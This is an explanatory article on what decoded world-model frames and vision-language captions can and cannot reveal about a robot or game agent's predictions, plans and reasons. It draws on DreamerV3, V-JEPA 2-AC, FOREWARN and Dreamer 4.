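# What Decoded Frames Can and Cannot Show About an AI Agent's Plan

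## How an agent's imagined future becomes pictures and then a caption

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's situation will change, usually given the agent's actions. Researchers build world models for game-playing programs, simulated bodies and robot arms so that an agent can practise or compare possible actions without carrying each one out. Many world models represent the situation as a latent state, a vector of numbers, and predict the next vector rather than the next image. A person cannot read these vectors, but a network called a decoder can turn one into an image, and a vision-language model (VLM), which produces text about images or video, can then describe that image.

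For an agent without language, decoded pictures are the most readable output. Captioning them produces a sentence such as "the robot reaches for the cup". The information in that caption has passed through several networks, each with its own training objective, so the caption may not accurately describe the agent's plan or its reasons.

### The parts

DreamerV3, an agent that learns games and control tasks by trial and error, has all the usual parts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, among them robot locomotion, Atari games and Minecraft. It works with the following components:

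- The encoder takes a camera image and produces numbers that summarise it.
- The latent state joins those numbers to a running memory of earlier images and actions.
- The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state without the next image.
- The decoder takes a latent state and produces an image.
- The actor takes a latent state and chooses an action.
- The critic takes a latent state and outputs its value, an estimate of total future reward.

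An imagined rollout is the sequence of latent states the dynamics model produces when it runs on its own output, without new camera images. In DreamerV3, the actor supplies an action at each step and the dynamics model predicts the next latent state. The rollout stops after 16 steps, and the critic estimates the total reward beyond that point.

The actor and the critic in this loop work on latent states without using the decoder, so a decoded frame (one image that the decoder produces from one latent state) is an extra output for human viewers. Hafner and colleagues published such frames for a maze and for a four-legged robot. They gave the world model five real images and the full list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames. Because the actions were supplied, these frames show what the model predicts will follow from them, not which actions the agent would have picked.

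### From the camera to the caption

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model for robot arms, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot video and used it in two laboratories to pick up and move objects. When an arm reaches for a cup, a single low-resolution camera films the scene. Anything outside the camera's view is missing from the start, as is anything a camera cannot register, such as the cup's weight.

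The encoder turns a 256 by 256 pixel frame into a 16 by 16 grid of cells, each holding 1,408 numbers. That makes about 360,000 numbers, more than the roughly 197,000 colour values in the image, so the encoder does not drop details for lack of room. Its training determines which details it keeps. It learned by predicting representations of hidden parts of videos, which favours predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, over unpredictable ones, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

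The world model also receives seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, which a picture shows only roughly. In the robot system of *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one set of decoders produces the camera views and a separate decoder produces the state of the robot's body. During imagined rollouts, the actor and the critics receive this decoded body state, so someone who watches only the images misses one of the inputs to the next action.

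The predictor then generates future latent states one at a time. It takes the current grid, the gripper numbers and a candidate action, and outputs the next grid, which becomes the input for the following step. An error in the cup's position at one step carries over into the next.

None of the steps so far requires a picture, so Assran and colleagues used a separate decoder to make the predictions visible. They decoded a rollout in which the gripper held a cup. The cup moved with the gripper, as it should, but ended slightly too low, and the background was blurred. The cup's final position is a prediction error, while the blur comes from the decoder. A viewer who has only the frames cannot tell these two kinds of error apart. One remedy is to encode and decode the real later image as well. A defect that also appears in that decoded image does not come from the rollout.

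Decoders can also add content. A decoder trained to match pixels must give every pixel a colour, even where the latent state doesn't specify what is there. It may draw an average of the possibilities, which looks blurry, or whatever its training images usually showed there. A crisp cup handle in a decoded frame may come from the decoder's training rather than the latent state.

The VLM adds the most, because it is trained to produce plausible text, and plausible descriptions of people and robots often state a purpose. Suppose the caption reads "the robot reaches for the cup to clear the table". The frames show the gripper and the cup, but the VLM inferred the purpose from how such scenes usually go. It would infer the same purpose from a video of any other arm in the same position. Captions can also be wrong about what the frames show, but even an accurate description of the frames would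 not support the stated purpose.

### Rollouts compared before acting, and rollouts used only in training

A rollout can influence an agent's action through decision-time planning or background planning. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) treats these as the two prevalent uses of a learned model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to evaluate possible futures before it acts. In background planning, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the agent uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment.

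V-JEPA 2-AC plans at decision time. An operator supplies a photograph of the goal, for example the cup in the gripper, and the encoder turns it into a latent state g. The planner draws many candidate action sequences at random and scores each one by

‖P(a; s, z) − g‖₁

where P is the latent state that the predictor outputs after the actions a, starting from the gripper numbers s and the current camera latent z. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, number by number, so a low score means that the predicted future resembles the photograph. The planner shifts its draws towards the best-scoring sequences, repeats this several times and returns the mean of the final distribution. The arm executes only the first action, and the whole procedure starts again from a new camera image.

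Here the rollouts influence what the arm does, but one decoded rollout shows little of the planning procedure. It doesn't show the score or the sequences that scored worse. Because the planner returns a mean, the chosen sequence may not be one of the candidates it scored.

During DreamerV3's training, the world model generates rollouts, the critic learns to estimate their long-term value, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high value. According to *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer agent, these rollouts start from states in the agent's past experience. When DreamerV3 acts in its environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it, so it doesn't compare possible futures at that moment.

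An engineer can still start a rollout from the current latent state, let the actor supply the actions, and decode the result. This may be a good forecast, because the same actor will choose the real actions. But the rollout exists only because the engineer ran it, and the agent would have acted the same way without it. A caption that begins "the agent is considering" would therefore be false of DreamerV3 in use, even if it described the frames well.

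### Enough to draw and enough to act

The best argument for reading frames is based on how DreamerV3 learns. Its decoder is trained to reconstruct the camera image from the latent state, and the reconstruction errors train the whole world model, including the encoder. Hafner and colleagues included this step to keep the latent state informative. When they blocked the learning signals from reconstruction and from reward and value in separate tests, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. A latent state trained this way must hold much of what the images show, and the actor uses the same latent state to choose actions.

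It does not follow that the frames contain what matters for the action. Two requirements need separate names:

- A latent state is control-sufficient if an agent that works from it alone can perform as well as an agent with the full history of observations and actions. This is the definition that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives.
- A latent state is picture-sufficient if a decoder can rebuild the camera image from it to a stated accuracy.

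A latent state can come close to picture sufficiency and still fail at control. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball four pixels wide covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, less than half a percent, so a decoder can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, describe this problem in Cup Catch, a simulated task with a cup and a small ball. Against a plain background, DreamerV3 scores 957, and their agent MuDreamer, which learns by predicting rewards, values and past actions, scores 931. When they replaced the background with videos of driving cars, their reimplementation of DreamerV3 scored 27.9, slightly below the 31.5 of random actions, while MuDreamer scored 904.5. They also decoded the latent states on three other tasks and found that DreamerV3 had reproduced details of the background but lost the agent's body.

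*Segment to Focus* (2026) reports the same problem in a related kind of model, which reproduced a distracting video with pixel accuracy. The paper counts this accuracy as evidence of failure, because the latent state had to carry the video to produce it. When training scored only the pixels inside a mask around the agent, the pictures were less faithful, with a sharp agent and only a vague texture around it, but the latent state carried less irrelevant content.

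Conversely, Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a compact state sufficient for control can discard details that a photorealistic image would need. For the reaching arm, the state may need only the cup's shape and position, not the pattern printed on it. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) removed the pixel decoder from a Dreamer agent. In small-scale experiments, the agent matched Dreamer in the default setting and did substantially better with visual distractions. MuZero, an older planning agent, never had a reconstruction objective.

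There are still reasons to keep reconstruction. *StarWM* (2026) warns that training without it can lose key information about the environment, and its system keeps a decoder but directs it to the relevant regions of the image. *TaskSense* (2026) takes a similar middle course, arguing that learning from rewards alone isn't an ideal objective either.

Burchi and Timofte trained a decoder to draw pictures from MuDreamer's latent state, but kept the decoder's errors from changing the agent. The decoder still drew accurate pictures on the standard tasks. Such pictures show that the latent state contains certain information, but not whether the actor uses it.

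The decoder D could map two latent states s and s′ to the same picture, D(s) = D(s′), even though the actor π chooses a different action in each, π(s) ≠ π(s′). The frames would then lack the information that makes the actions differ, so a more careful caption could not recover it.

### Three claims

Statements about an agent's imagined future differ in strength, and they need different evidence.

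A prediction claim is a claim that the world model predicts something, such as the gripper closing around the cup. It needs evidence that the prediction comes from the latent state, since the decoder or the VLM could have added it. This evidence can come from a probe, a small model trained to read a specific fact from the latent state, such as the distance between gripper and cup. It also helps to decode latent states in which the gripper is known not to close around the cup and check that the frames and captions change accordingly.

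The predicted future may also be wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three deliberately simple tasks. They ran each world model forward on recorded actions and compared the predicted latent states with those the encoder produced from the real observations. On a task with a pole on a moving cart, all three systems, when trained on pixels, departed from the true path within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Probes recovered positions well, mostly with 0 to 7 per cent of the error of a shuffled baseline, but velocities less well, with 3 to 22 per cent. A caption about position, such as "the pole leans left", is therefore safer than one about velocity, such as "the pole is slowing down".

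A plan claim is a claim that the agent's present action depends on a representation of X. Neither accurate frames nor success at the task establishes this. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. Testing the last condition requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. For the reaching arm, one would alter the part of the latent state that represents the cup's future position and see whether the arm heads for the altered position. With a decision-time planner, the program code provides part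 of the evidence because it specifies how rollouts determine the action, but the caption must still describe a rollout on which the choice depended.

A reason claim is a claim that the agent chose this action over another because of Y, where Y is a goal, a comparison of values or a belief. Supporting it requires changing Y, keeping the rest of the situation fixed and showing that the choice changes. If Y is a comparison, the rejected alternatives and their scores are also needed. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the obvious test is to replace the goal photograph with a different one.

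The pick-and-place trials of Assran and colleagues show that the reason for a robot's movement can be absent from the frames. The operators gave the planner three photographs to work towards: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in its final position. The planner used the first for four time steps, the second for the next ten, and the third for the last four, switching automatically. If the object is a cup and the arm begins to carry it away at step five, it does so because the step counter has triggered the switch to the second photograph. A VLM might caption the same movement as "the robot moves the cup to make room", giving a reason that no part of the system represents.

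## FOREWARN: a vision-language model describes a robot's imagined grasps

FOREWARN, a robot system that Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) presented in *From Foresight to Forethought*, uses captions to choose a plan before the robot moves, whereas rollouts are usually captioned for human readers after the agent has acted. A VLM describes six imagined futures in words, and the robot carries out the plan whose description best fits the user's request. The paper also measures how often such captions are correct for decoded frames, real camera images and latent states, which is rarely done.

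### From a hundred action plans to one

The robot is a single arm with one camera on its wrist and another in front of it. It picks up a cup, picks up a bag of chips, or moves a fork into a bowl. It can do each task in several ways, and the right one depends on the request. To serve water to a guest, for instance, the arm should hold the cup by the handle and keep its fingers out of the water.

The movements come from a base policy, a network that learned to imitate 100 human-operated demonstrations per task. In half of the cup demonstrations the arm took the handle, and in the other half it took the rim. The policy can therefore produce either grasp, as well as failures such as knocking the cup over, and it has no input for the user's request. FOREWARN leaves the policy unchanged and selects among its proposals, in four steps:

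1. The base policy draws 100 action plans from the current camera images and the position of the arm. The system reduces them to six.
2. A DreamerV3 world model predicts 64 future latent states for each of the six plans. The system keeps every fourth one, which leaves 16.
3. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an openly available VLM, turns the 16 latent states into a sentence such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
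4. The same model receives the six sentences and the user's request, and answers a multiple-choice question about which plan fits best. The robot executes that plan.

The paper gives two accounts of how the sampled plans are reduced to six. In the main text, non-maximum suppression discards near-duplicates, while the appendix describes clustering, where each of the six plans is the average of a group of similar movements. If the appendix is right, the robot may execute a plan that the base policy never sampled.

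For each task, Wu and colleagues had the 100 demonstrations and 250 recordings of the base policy, including its failures. They trained the world model on 300 of these and tested it on the other 50. The recordings contained no rewards, so the world model learned to predict images but not reward. FOREWARN doesn't use the actor that Dreamer normally trains inside its imagined futures, because the base policy supplies the actions.

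Llama's image encoder normally converts a picture into tokens, the units that a language model processes. For the captioning step, the researchers replaced that encoder with the world model's encoder and dynamics model, and added one linear layer that converts each latent state into a single token. They then fine-tuned about 0.27 per cent of the model's parameters on hand-written sentences describing what the robot did in the recordings.

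The robot decodes no frames when it chooses. The decoder helped train the world model, and the researchers looked at its pictures to select the best version. The decoded frames in the paper's figures are for readers.

### How often the captions were right

The researchers tested the captions by judging by hand whether each one matched what the robot did when it executed the plan. They also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM, without fine-tuning it. They gave it 16 images in time order and instructed it to attend to the part of the object being gripped and not to invent a contact position.

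| Captioning model and its input | Fine-tuned | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, decoded frames of the predicted future | No | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, camera images of the true future | No | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Llama, current images and the action plan as text | Yes | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Llama, predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | Yes | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama, latent states encoded from the true future | Yes | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

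The table's caption gives 50 rollouts for this test, but the text gives 30 for each task. With 30 rollouts on a single task, a score near one half has a standard error of about 0.09. Chance could easily explain the difference between 0.82 and 0.85, but not the difference between 0.35 and 0.82.

In one example from the bag task, the gripper closed on the middle of the bag. GPT-4o described the decoded frames as showing a grasp of the edge, and made the same mistake with the real camera images. The Llama model that had only the current images and the action plan also made this mistake. Both versions that read latent states correctly identified the middle.

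The user had asked the robot to touch as little of the bag as possible so that the chips would not break. A grasp at the edge meets that request, unlike a squeeze in the middle. Someone who relied on the caption would have approved a plan that could crush the chips, and they would have seen nothing wrong in the caption because people often lift a bag by its edge.

### Where the errors come from

An incorrect caption of a decoded frame may be due to the world model, the decoder or the captioner. GPT-4o's captions were wrong 48 per cent of the time even when it was given real images of the true future, which involved neither the world model nor the decoder. GPT-4o also made the mistake about the bag with real images, so the captioner alone is enough to explain it.

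The world model's share of the failures is harder to determine. The Llama model's score fell by only 0.03 when it read predicted latent states instead of states encoded from the true future, which suggests that prediction errors did little harm. But when Wu and colleagues evaluated each component separately, the world model scored 0.78, the captions 0.80 and the final choice 0.93 for the original requests. They name the world model's imprecise predictions as the main cause of the system's failures.

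FOREWARN trained its captioner on predicted latent states paired with sentences about the real outcome, which may explain part of this discrepancy. If the world model makes the same mistake before most handle grasps, the captioner can learn to write "by the handle" whenever it receives that mistaken prediction. The caption would then correctly describe what the robot goes on to do, but not what the world model predicted. The scores in the table measure how well the captions forecast real events. Claiming that the captions also describe the world model's predictions would require evidence that they match the rollout.

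GPT-4o's score fell from 0.52 to 0.35 when decoded frames replaced camera images. It is unknown how much of this drop came from the decoder, because the decoded frames contain both prediction errors and drawing errors. Encoding and decoding the true future images, then captioning the result, would have separated the two. If prediction errors hurt GPT-4o as little as they hurt the Llama model, most of the drop comes from the decoder, which draws images of only 64 by 64 pixels. This inference is rough because it applies a result from one captioner to another.

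### Do latent states beat frames?

The two models differed in their training as well as their input, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.35 does not show that a VLM should read latent states and ignore frames. GPT-4o had no examples from these tasks, whereas the Llama model had learned from hundreds of recordings, with labels that named the same kinds of grasp as the test. Wu and colleagues present the gap as evidence for the value of fine-tuning, although elsewhere they credit the use of latent states.

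A fair test would fine-tune the same Llama model on decoded frames with the same labels, but the appendix contains no such baseline. The only fine-tuned model that received images was given just the current ones, with the action plan written out as text. It scored 0.37, so fine-tuning was not enough without a prediction of the future, but that score doesn't measure how well a model could learn to read predicted frames.

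Another argument for latent states does not depend on this experiment. The decoder produces frames from the latent state alone, so a good enough reader could recover from that state anything the frames show about the rollout, as well as information the frames can lack. In practice, the size of this advantage depends on the available readers, and existing VLMs were trained on pictures.

*World Pilot* (2026) also gives a VLM predicted latent states rather than decoded images. The latents come from a world-action model, a robot policy trained to predict future video together with actions. The stated reason is that pixels carry texture, lighting, background and generation errors that are irrelevant to the action. This is a plausible reason for the design, but it doesn't show how much information decoded frames lose.

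Decoded frames can be good enough when the outcomes look very different. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), from the same laboratory as FOREWARN, gave decoded DreamerV3 frames to Gemini 3 Flash, a general VLM that they did not fine-tune. One task was to put a cup into the left or the right bin, and the choice of bin is much easier to see than whether a finger touches a handle or a rim. With clear instructions, a selector modelled on FOREWARN raised success on this task from 35 to 80 per cent. These figures measure the whole system, and the researchers assumed that the captions were correct and complete.

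### Contact and intent in robot video

GPT-4o is an old model, so its score of 0.52 on real images might be out of date. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus et al., 2026) tested newer VLMs on simulated video of a robot arm trying to pick up an object surrounded by clutter. For each rollout, the models chose one of five outcomes, success or one of four kinds of failure, instead of writing a description. The test used 200 rollouts from each of three robot policies.

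Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robotics, had the best average accuracy, at 51.6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 reached 51.2 per cent, Qwen3.5 45.2 and Molmo2 28.2. These figures are not directly comparable with the FOREWARN scores, because here the VLMs chose among five outcomes instead of describing a grasp. But in both tests they had trouble with contact between gripper and object. Here too, the video came from neither a world model nor a decoder.

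Guru and colleagues also found patterns in the errors. When the gripper had touched nothing, the VLMs tended to report that it had made contact and attempted a grasp, and Gemini 3.1 did this more than half of the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 classified over half of one policy's successful rollouts as failed grasps. An invented attempt is especially misleading in a caption about a plan, because "The robot tries to grasp the cup" attributes an aim to the arm, and a reader will assume that the video contained evidence for it.

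The evidence that models can infer intent from video is weaker. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 180,000 instructional and first-person videos to infer a person's overall goal and the steps that would achieve it. One model captioned segments of each video, and a language model then used the captions to write a goal, such as "cook tomato and eggs", and revised its draft.

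The goals in this training set are a language model's summaries of what people achieve in the videos. For a cooking video, the summary is probably close to what the cook intended, because people film such videos to demonstrate a familiar result. Such summaries are a poor guide to why a robot moves as it does, because its movements may have unfamiliar causes, such as the step counter that switches goal photographs in V-JEPA 2-AC.

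### When the caption helps to make the choice

In FOREWARN, captions affect what the robot does. Wu and colleagues measured success on requests they had used in training and on new ones that called for a different behaviour. They also trained a classifier to label the same predicted latent states as success or failure without captions.

| Task and request | Base policy | FOREWARN | Classifier without captions |
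|---|---|---|---|
| Cup: serve water to a guest (trained) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cup: the handle is covered in oil (new) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Bag: touch as little as possible (trained) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bag: hold it as securely as possible (new) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Fork: keep it clean for eating (trained) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fork: grip as large an area as possible (new) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

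The paper reports 20 trials for each method, but its margins of error match those expected from ten trials, perhaps because each request had ten. A single difference of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence. But FOREWARN outperforms the base policy on all six requests, and the classifier's drop on the new requests is too large to be chance.

The structure of the system shows how captions enter the decision. Let zᵢ be the 16 latent states for plan i, and let ℓ be the user's request. The first query writes a caption cᵢ for each plan, and the second chooses a plan i*:

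cᵢ = Narrate(zᵢ, ℓ)

i* = Choose(c₁, …, c₆, ℓ)

The second query receives the captions and the request but no latent states, so the world model's predictions can affect the choice only through the captions. A caption can therefore support a claim about why the system chose a plan. For example, "the system chose plan 3 because its caption described a handle grasp and the user wanted to serve water" refers to inputs that the choice depended on.

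The new requests provide behavioural evidence for the same claim. The request to serve a guest water calls for grasping the handle, while the request that mentions an oily handle calls for grasping the rim, so a system with a fixed preference could not succeed 80 per cent of the time on both. The classifier had a fixed standard because it had learned to recognise success under the original request. A more direct test would be to swap the captions of two plans without changing the plans, then check whether the choice follows the captions.

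A caption can be wrong about what a plan will do and still be the reason the system chose that plan. Suppose the captioner had written "grasps the edge" for the plan that squeezed the middle of the bag, and the second query had selected that plan to protect the chips. The caption would be false, but it would explain the choice. A record of the captions is therefore useful for explaining bad choices by a system like FOREWARN, provided that an investigator also checks what the robot did.

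Other text from the VLM needs more caution. In the paper's examples, the model also explains its choice, but the system's structure does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate. The captioner also receives the user's request, so if a caption reads "grasps the handle to serve the guest", the words "to serve the guest" may have come from the request rather than the rollout.

Sometimes the captions and the request do not determine the choice. Yuan and colleagues gave their robot vague instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", which either of two bins would satisfy. The selector modelled on FOREWARN usually picked a plan anyway, and its selected action failed in 40 per cent of these trials. The captions and the instruction would not reveal why it preferred one bin, because the reason lay inside the VLM. The researchers then calibrated the selector on labelled examples so that it keeps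 every sufficiently likely option. If several remain, the robot asks the user which one they meant.

None of this explains why the base policy proposed those plans. The policy receives camera images and the arm's position, and draws its plans before the world model or the VLM runs. It has no access to the request, the predicted futures or the captions. With the cup, it satisfied the request for a handle grasp in 30 per cent of trials and the request for a rim grasp in 50 per cent. If that difference is real, the policy tends towards the rim even though its demonstrations were evenly divided between the two grasps. Captions could show this tendency, but explaining it would require studying the policy itself, for example by changing its demonstrations or camera images and observing how its proposals change.

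The same limit applies to missing actions. If all six plans would knock the cup over, FOREWARN still has to choose one, and the captions cannot show why no good grasp was available. Yuan and colleagues added a "none of the above" option for this case. When it is the only option left after calibration, the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the corrections.

### Comparing futures with language without a caption

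A planner can also compare imagined futures with a request without captioning them. In the system of Chen and colleagues, the imagined future is text describing a sequence of actions and the changes that follow from them. A second language model, called the critic, scores each sequence, and the planner selects the one with the lowest score. The critic learned to give sensible next steps a lower score than steps from an unrelated task, and to penalise steps in the wrong order. Because the world model writes the text itself, no captioner can misdescribe the prediction. But the critic outputs only a number, so the text shows which futures the planner compared but not why one of them scored lower.

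Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed text from the prediction altogether in *Grounded World Model*. They started from a model trained to find videos that match a written description. It converts both a video and a sentence into vectors, and the more similar the vectors are, the better the sentence fits the video. The researchers kept this model fixed and trained a predictor to output its internal representation of a future video, given the current image and a candidate action. To specify the action, they drew the robot's future positions as pictures with everything else left black. Each candidate a then receives the cost

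C(a) = −⟨f(a), g⟩

where f(a) is the vector for the predicted future, g is the vector for the instruction together with the current image, and the brackets stand for their cosine similarity. The planner executes the candidate with the lowest cost.

In a simulated test with 288 unseen tasks, the planner chose among 12 movements and succeeded 87 per cent of the time. When given the true future instead of the predicted one, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also tried a version that used another model, DreamDojo, to generate future video as pixels, then encoded that video for the same comparison. This version succeeded in 17 per cent of tasks.

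This compares latent states with frames better than FOREWARN does, because the part that reads the future stayed the same. The comparison is still imperfect because the model that predicted the future changed. The 93 per cent result also came from encoded video, but of the true future, so pictures can carry the information the planner needs. The problem was with the generated pictures, which may have lost that information or looked too unlike real video for the encoder to extract it.

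The costs are more useful than a single caption for explaining why the planner chose a future, because they list all the alternatives with the number that decided between them. An investigator can change the instruction and recompute the list. However, the costs do not show which feature of a future made it similar to the instruction. In two failures that Li and colleagues recorded on a real robot, the planner chose an object close to the correct one, and a cost alone cannot show whether the position, the colour or something else caused the error.

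The costs also explain only part of the movement. In the simulated and real pick-up tasks, a separate program proposed 16 possible grasps without reading the instruction. The planner used the language-based costs to select an object, then picked a feasible grasp of that object based on the grasp program's confidence score. An instruction to pick up the banana would explain why the arm chose the banana over the cube. But the grasp program determined whether the arm gripped the banana at one end or in the middle, so a caption that linked the grip to the instruction would be wrong.

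## Dreamer: imagined futures that train the agent, and the value behind its choices

FOREWARN and the planner of Li and colleagues compare imagined futures before the robot moves, so a record of the comparison explains part of the robot's choice. Dreamer-family agents use imagined futures only in training, so those futures affect a trained agent's choices only through its network weights.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training.

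### How a rollout changes the actor

At each step of a training rollout, another of DreamerV3's networks predicts the reward. The algorithm then works backwards through the rollout and computes a return for each state, which estimates the total future reward from that point:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁), with R₁₆ = v₁₆

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and vₜ is the critic's value. The factor cₜ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it has ended. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward loses 0.3 per cent of its worth with each step of delay. The parameter λ is 0.95, so at each step the λ-return puts 95 per cent of the weight on the return from the next imagined step and 5 per cent on the critic's value. The rollout has 16 states, and the last one contributes only the critic's value, so the return for the first state includes 15 predicted rewards.

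DreamerV3 compares this return with the critic's value for the same state. If the return is higher, the sampled action did better than the critic estimated, so training makes the actor more likely to choose it in similar states. If the return is lower, the action becomes less likely. The size of the change depends on the difference Rₜ − vₜ. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the difference, so it treats an action slightly better than the estimate the same as one far better.

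The critic learns from the same returns. In DreamerV3, it also learns from real rewards in the agent's stored experience, which helps in environments where the world model predicts rewards badly.

The actor's tendency to choose an action is therefore the combined result of many comparisons made during training. Few if any of them started from the agent's current state, and the actor does not store them. Explaining a single action in these terms would mean describing how the agent learned, and no rollout from the current state contains that information.

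### How the two versions act

DreamerV3 acts without lookahead, so deleting the decoder and the critic from a fully trained agent would not change its actions.

Some of DreamerV3's actions have no reason behind them. Hafner and colleagues mixed 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into its choice among discrete actions to keep any probability from reaching zero. In Minecraft the agent acts 20 times a second, so about one action every five seconds is drawn with all actions equally likely. A caption that gave any purpose for that action would be wrong.

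The Dreamer 4 paper's description suggests that this agent also acts without lookahead, though the paper doesn't say so outright. A large network, the transformer, processes recent frames and the current task. Small output networks, called heads, then produce the action, the predicted reward and the value. The policy head, which is Dreamer 4's actor, selects the keyboard and mouse actions. The paper describes no step at which the agent generates several futures and compares them, and it says that the researchers decoded imagined sequences "for visualization". The policy head also learned to predict the actions of the next eight time steps, but these are separate outputs that don't affect the current action.

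Dreamer 4 separates predicting frames from choosing actions in another way. Hafner and colleagues prevented the part of the transformer that predicts future frames from using the task. Given the same recent frames and actions, it predicts the same range of futures whether the task is to mine logs or place a crafting table. The task can affect the imagined frames only through the actions that the policy head selects.

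Imagination training changed only the policy and value heads. It raised the share of episodes in which the agent made an iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent, and the share in which it found a diamond from 0 to 0.7 per cent. The transformer that predicts the frames stayed fixed, so a change in that network did not cause the better choices.

The researchers also let a person play inside the world model with a keyboard and mouse. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model they tested. This is good evidence for prediction claims, because the frames responded correctly to a wide range of actions. It also means the frames depend on the actions supplied, whether they come from the agent or a person. A VLM that watched the player build a wall might mistakenly write that the agent plans to build one.

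A decoded rollout from the current state is one sampled forecast of what will happen if the actor chooses the actions, since both the actor and the world model sample at random. The forecast also depends on the recordings used to train the world model. For Dreamer 4, the researchers trained the frame predictions on an even sample of human play and left out the sequences they had selected for success, to avoid "optimistic generations". A world model trained mainly on successes would tend to predict success, and a captioner could mistake this for determination in the agent.

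The actor's computation could still contain a plan, but finding one would require probes and interventions because the agent produces no rollout that could show it.

### How much of the value falls within the frames

A rollout of the length used in training covers 15 steps. To see how much of the value comes from rewards in that stretch, suppose that the agent receives the same reward at every step for ever. The first n steps then hold this share of the discounted total:

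1 − γⁿ

| Length of rollout | Duration in Minecraft | Share of discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 0.75 seconds | 4.4% |
| 45 steps | 2.25 seconds | 12.6% |
| 231 steps | 11.6 seconds | 50% |
| 766 steps | 38.3 seconds | 90% |

The 45-step row matches the length of the DreamerV3 predictions that Hafner and colleagues published as pictures.

Imagined rewards have even less direct weight in the λ-return, because the formula includes the critic's value estimate at every step. A reward k steps ahead has weight (γλ)ᵏ. With a reward of 1 per step, the imagined rewards contribute about 10.5 over 15 steps to a total return of 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333. They therefore supply about 3.2 per cent of the return, and the critic's values supply the rest. The critic learned those values from earlier returns that also contained rewards, but those rewards came from other rollouts and from real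 episodes, which a viewer of these frames does not see.

The figures assume a constant, endless reward. If the same reward stopped after 30 steps, the first 15 would hold 51 per cent of the value. If the only reward came at the tenth step, the frames would cover all of it, but they would cover none of it if it came after the fifteenth. In the tenth-step case, the λ-return would still take only about 63 per cent of the reward's value directly from the imagined reward, and the rest would come through the critic's values for earlier states.

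Rewards within the decoded frames can also make up a large share of the difference between two actions' values, even when they are a small share of each value. Suppose that two actions lead to the same rewards except for one, which falls within the next 15 steps. Both values may be near 333, but the entire difference between them comes from the steps shown in the frames. A viewer could see the event that makes one action better, but would still need to know that this event was the one that mattered and that the later rewards were equal.

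Experienced Minecraft players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to obtain a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found at least one diamond during training, although each imagined rollout covered less than a second of play. Intermediate rewards helped. In each episode, the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. The critic carried information about these rewards back to earlier states.

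The discount rules out some natural-sounding explanations, such as "the agent chops the tree so that it can get a diamond". A reward of 1 that arrives 24,000 steps later adds only about 5 × 10⁻³² to the return, so practically all the value of chopping the tree comes from the rewards for the log and the next few items. A VLM that has learned from descriptions of human play would probably still give the diamond explanation, because a person chops the first tree with the diamond in mind.

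Dreamer 4 uses the same discount, but the paper states neither λ nor the length of the rollouts, so the same calculation isn't possible. Its path to the diamond comes from a list of 25 tasks that the researchers wrote and that the agent receives one at a time. The list begins with mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks, and ends with mining diamonds. If the agent is mining cobblestone, that is partly because of its current position in the list, which no frame shows.

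### Printing the value beside the frames

The critic's value would add information that the decoded frames lack. In Minecraft, for example, decoded frames might show the player breaking a tree trunk. Only the first log of the episode earns a reward. DreamerV3 receives a separate list of what it has obtained so far, so its latent state can distinguish a first log from a later one even if the frames are identical. An accurate critic would give the two situations different values. Kim states the general point as a proposition that two histories can lead to the same predicted observations and still differ in the value of an action, if the observations omit something that affects reward.

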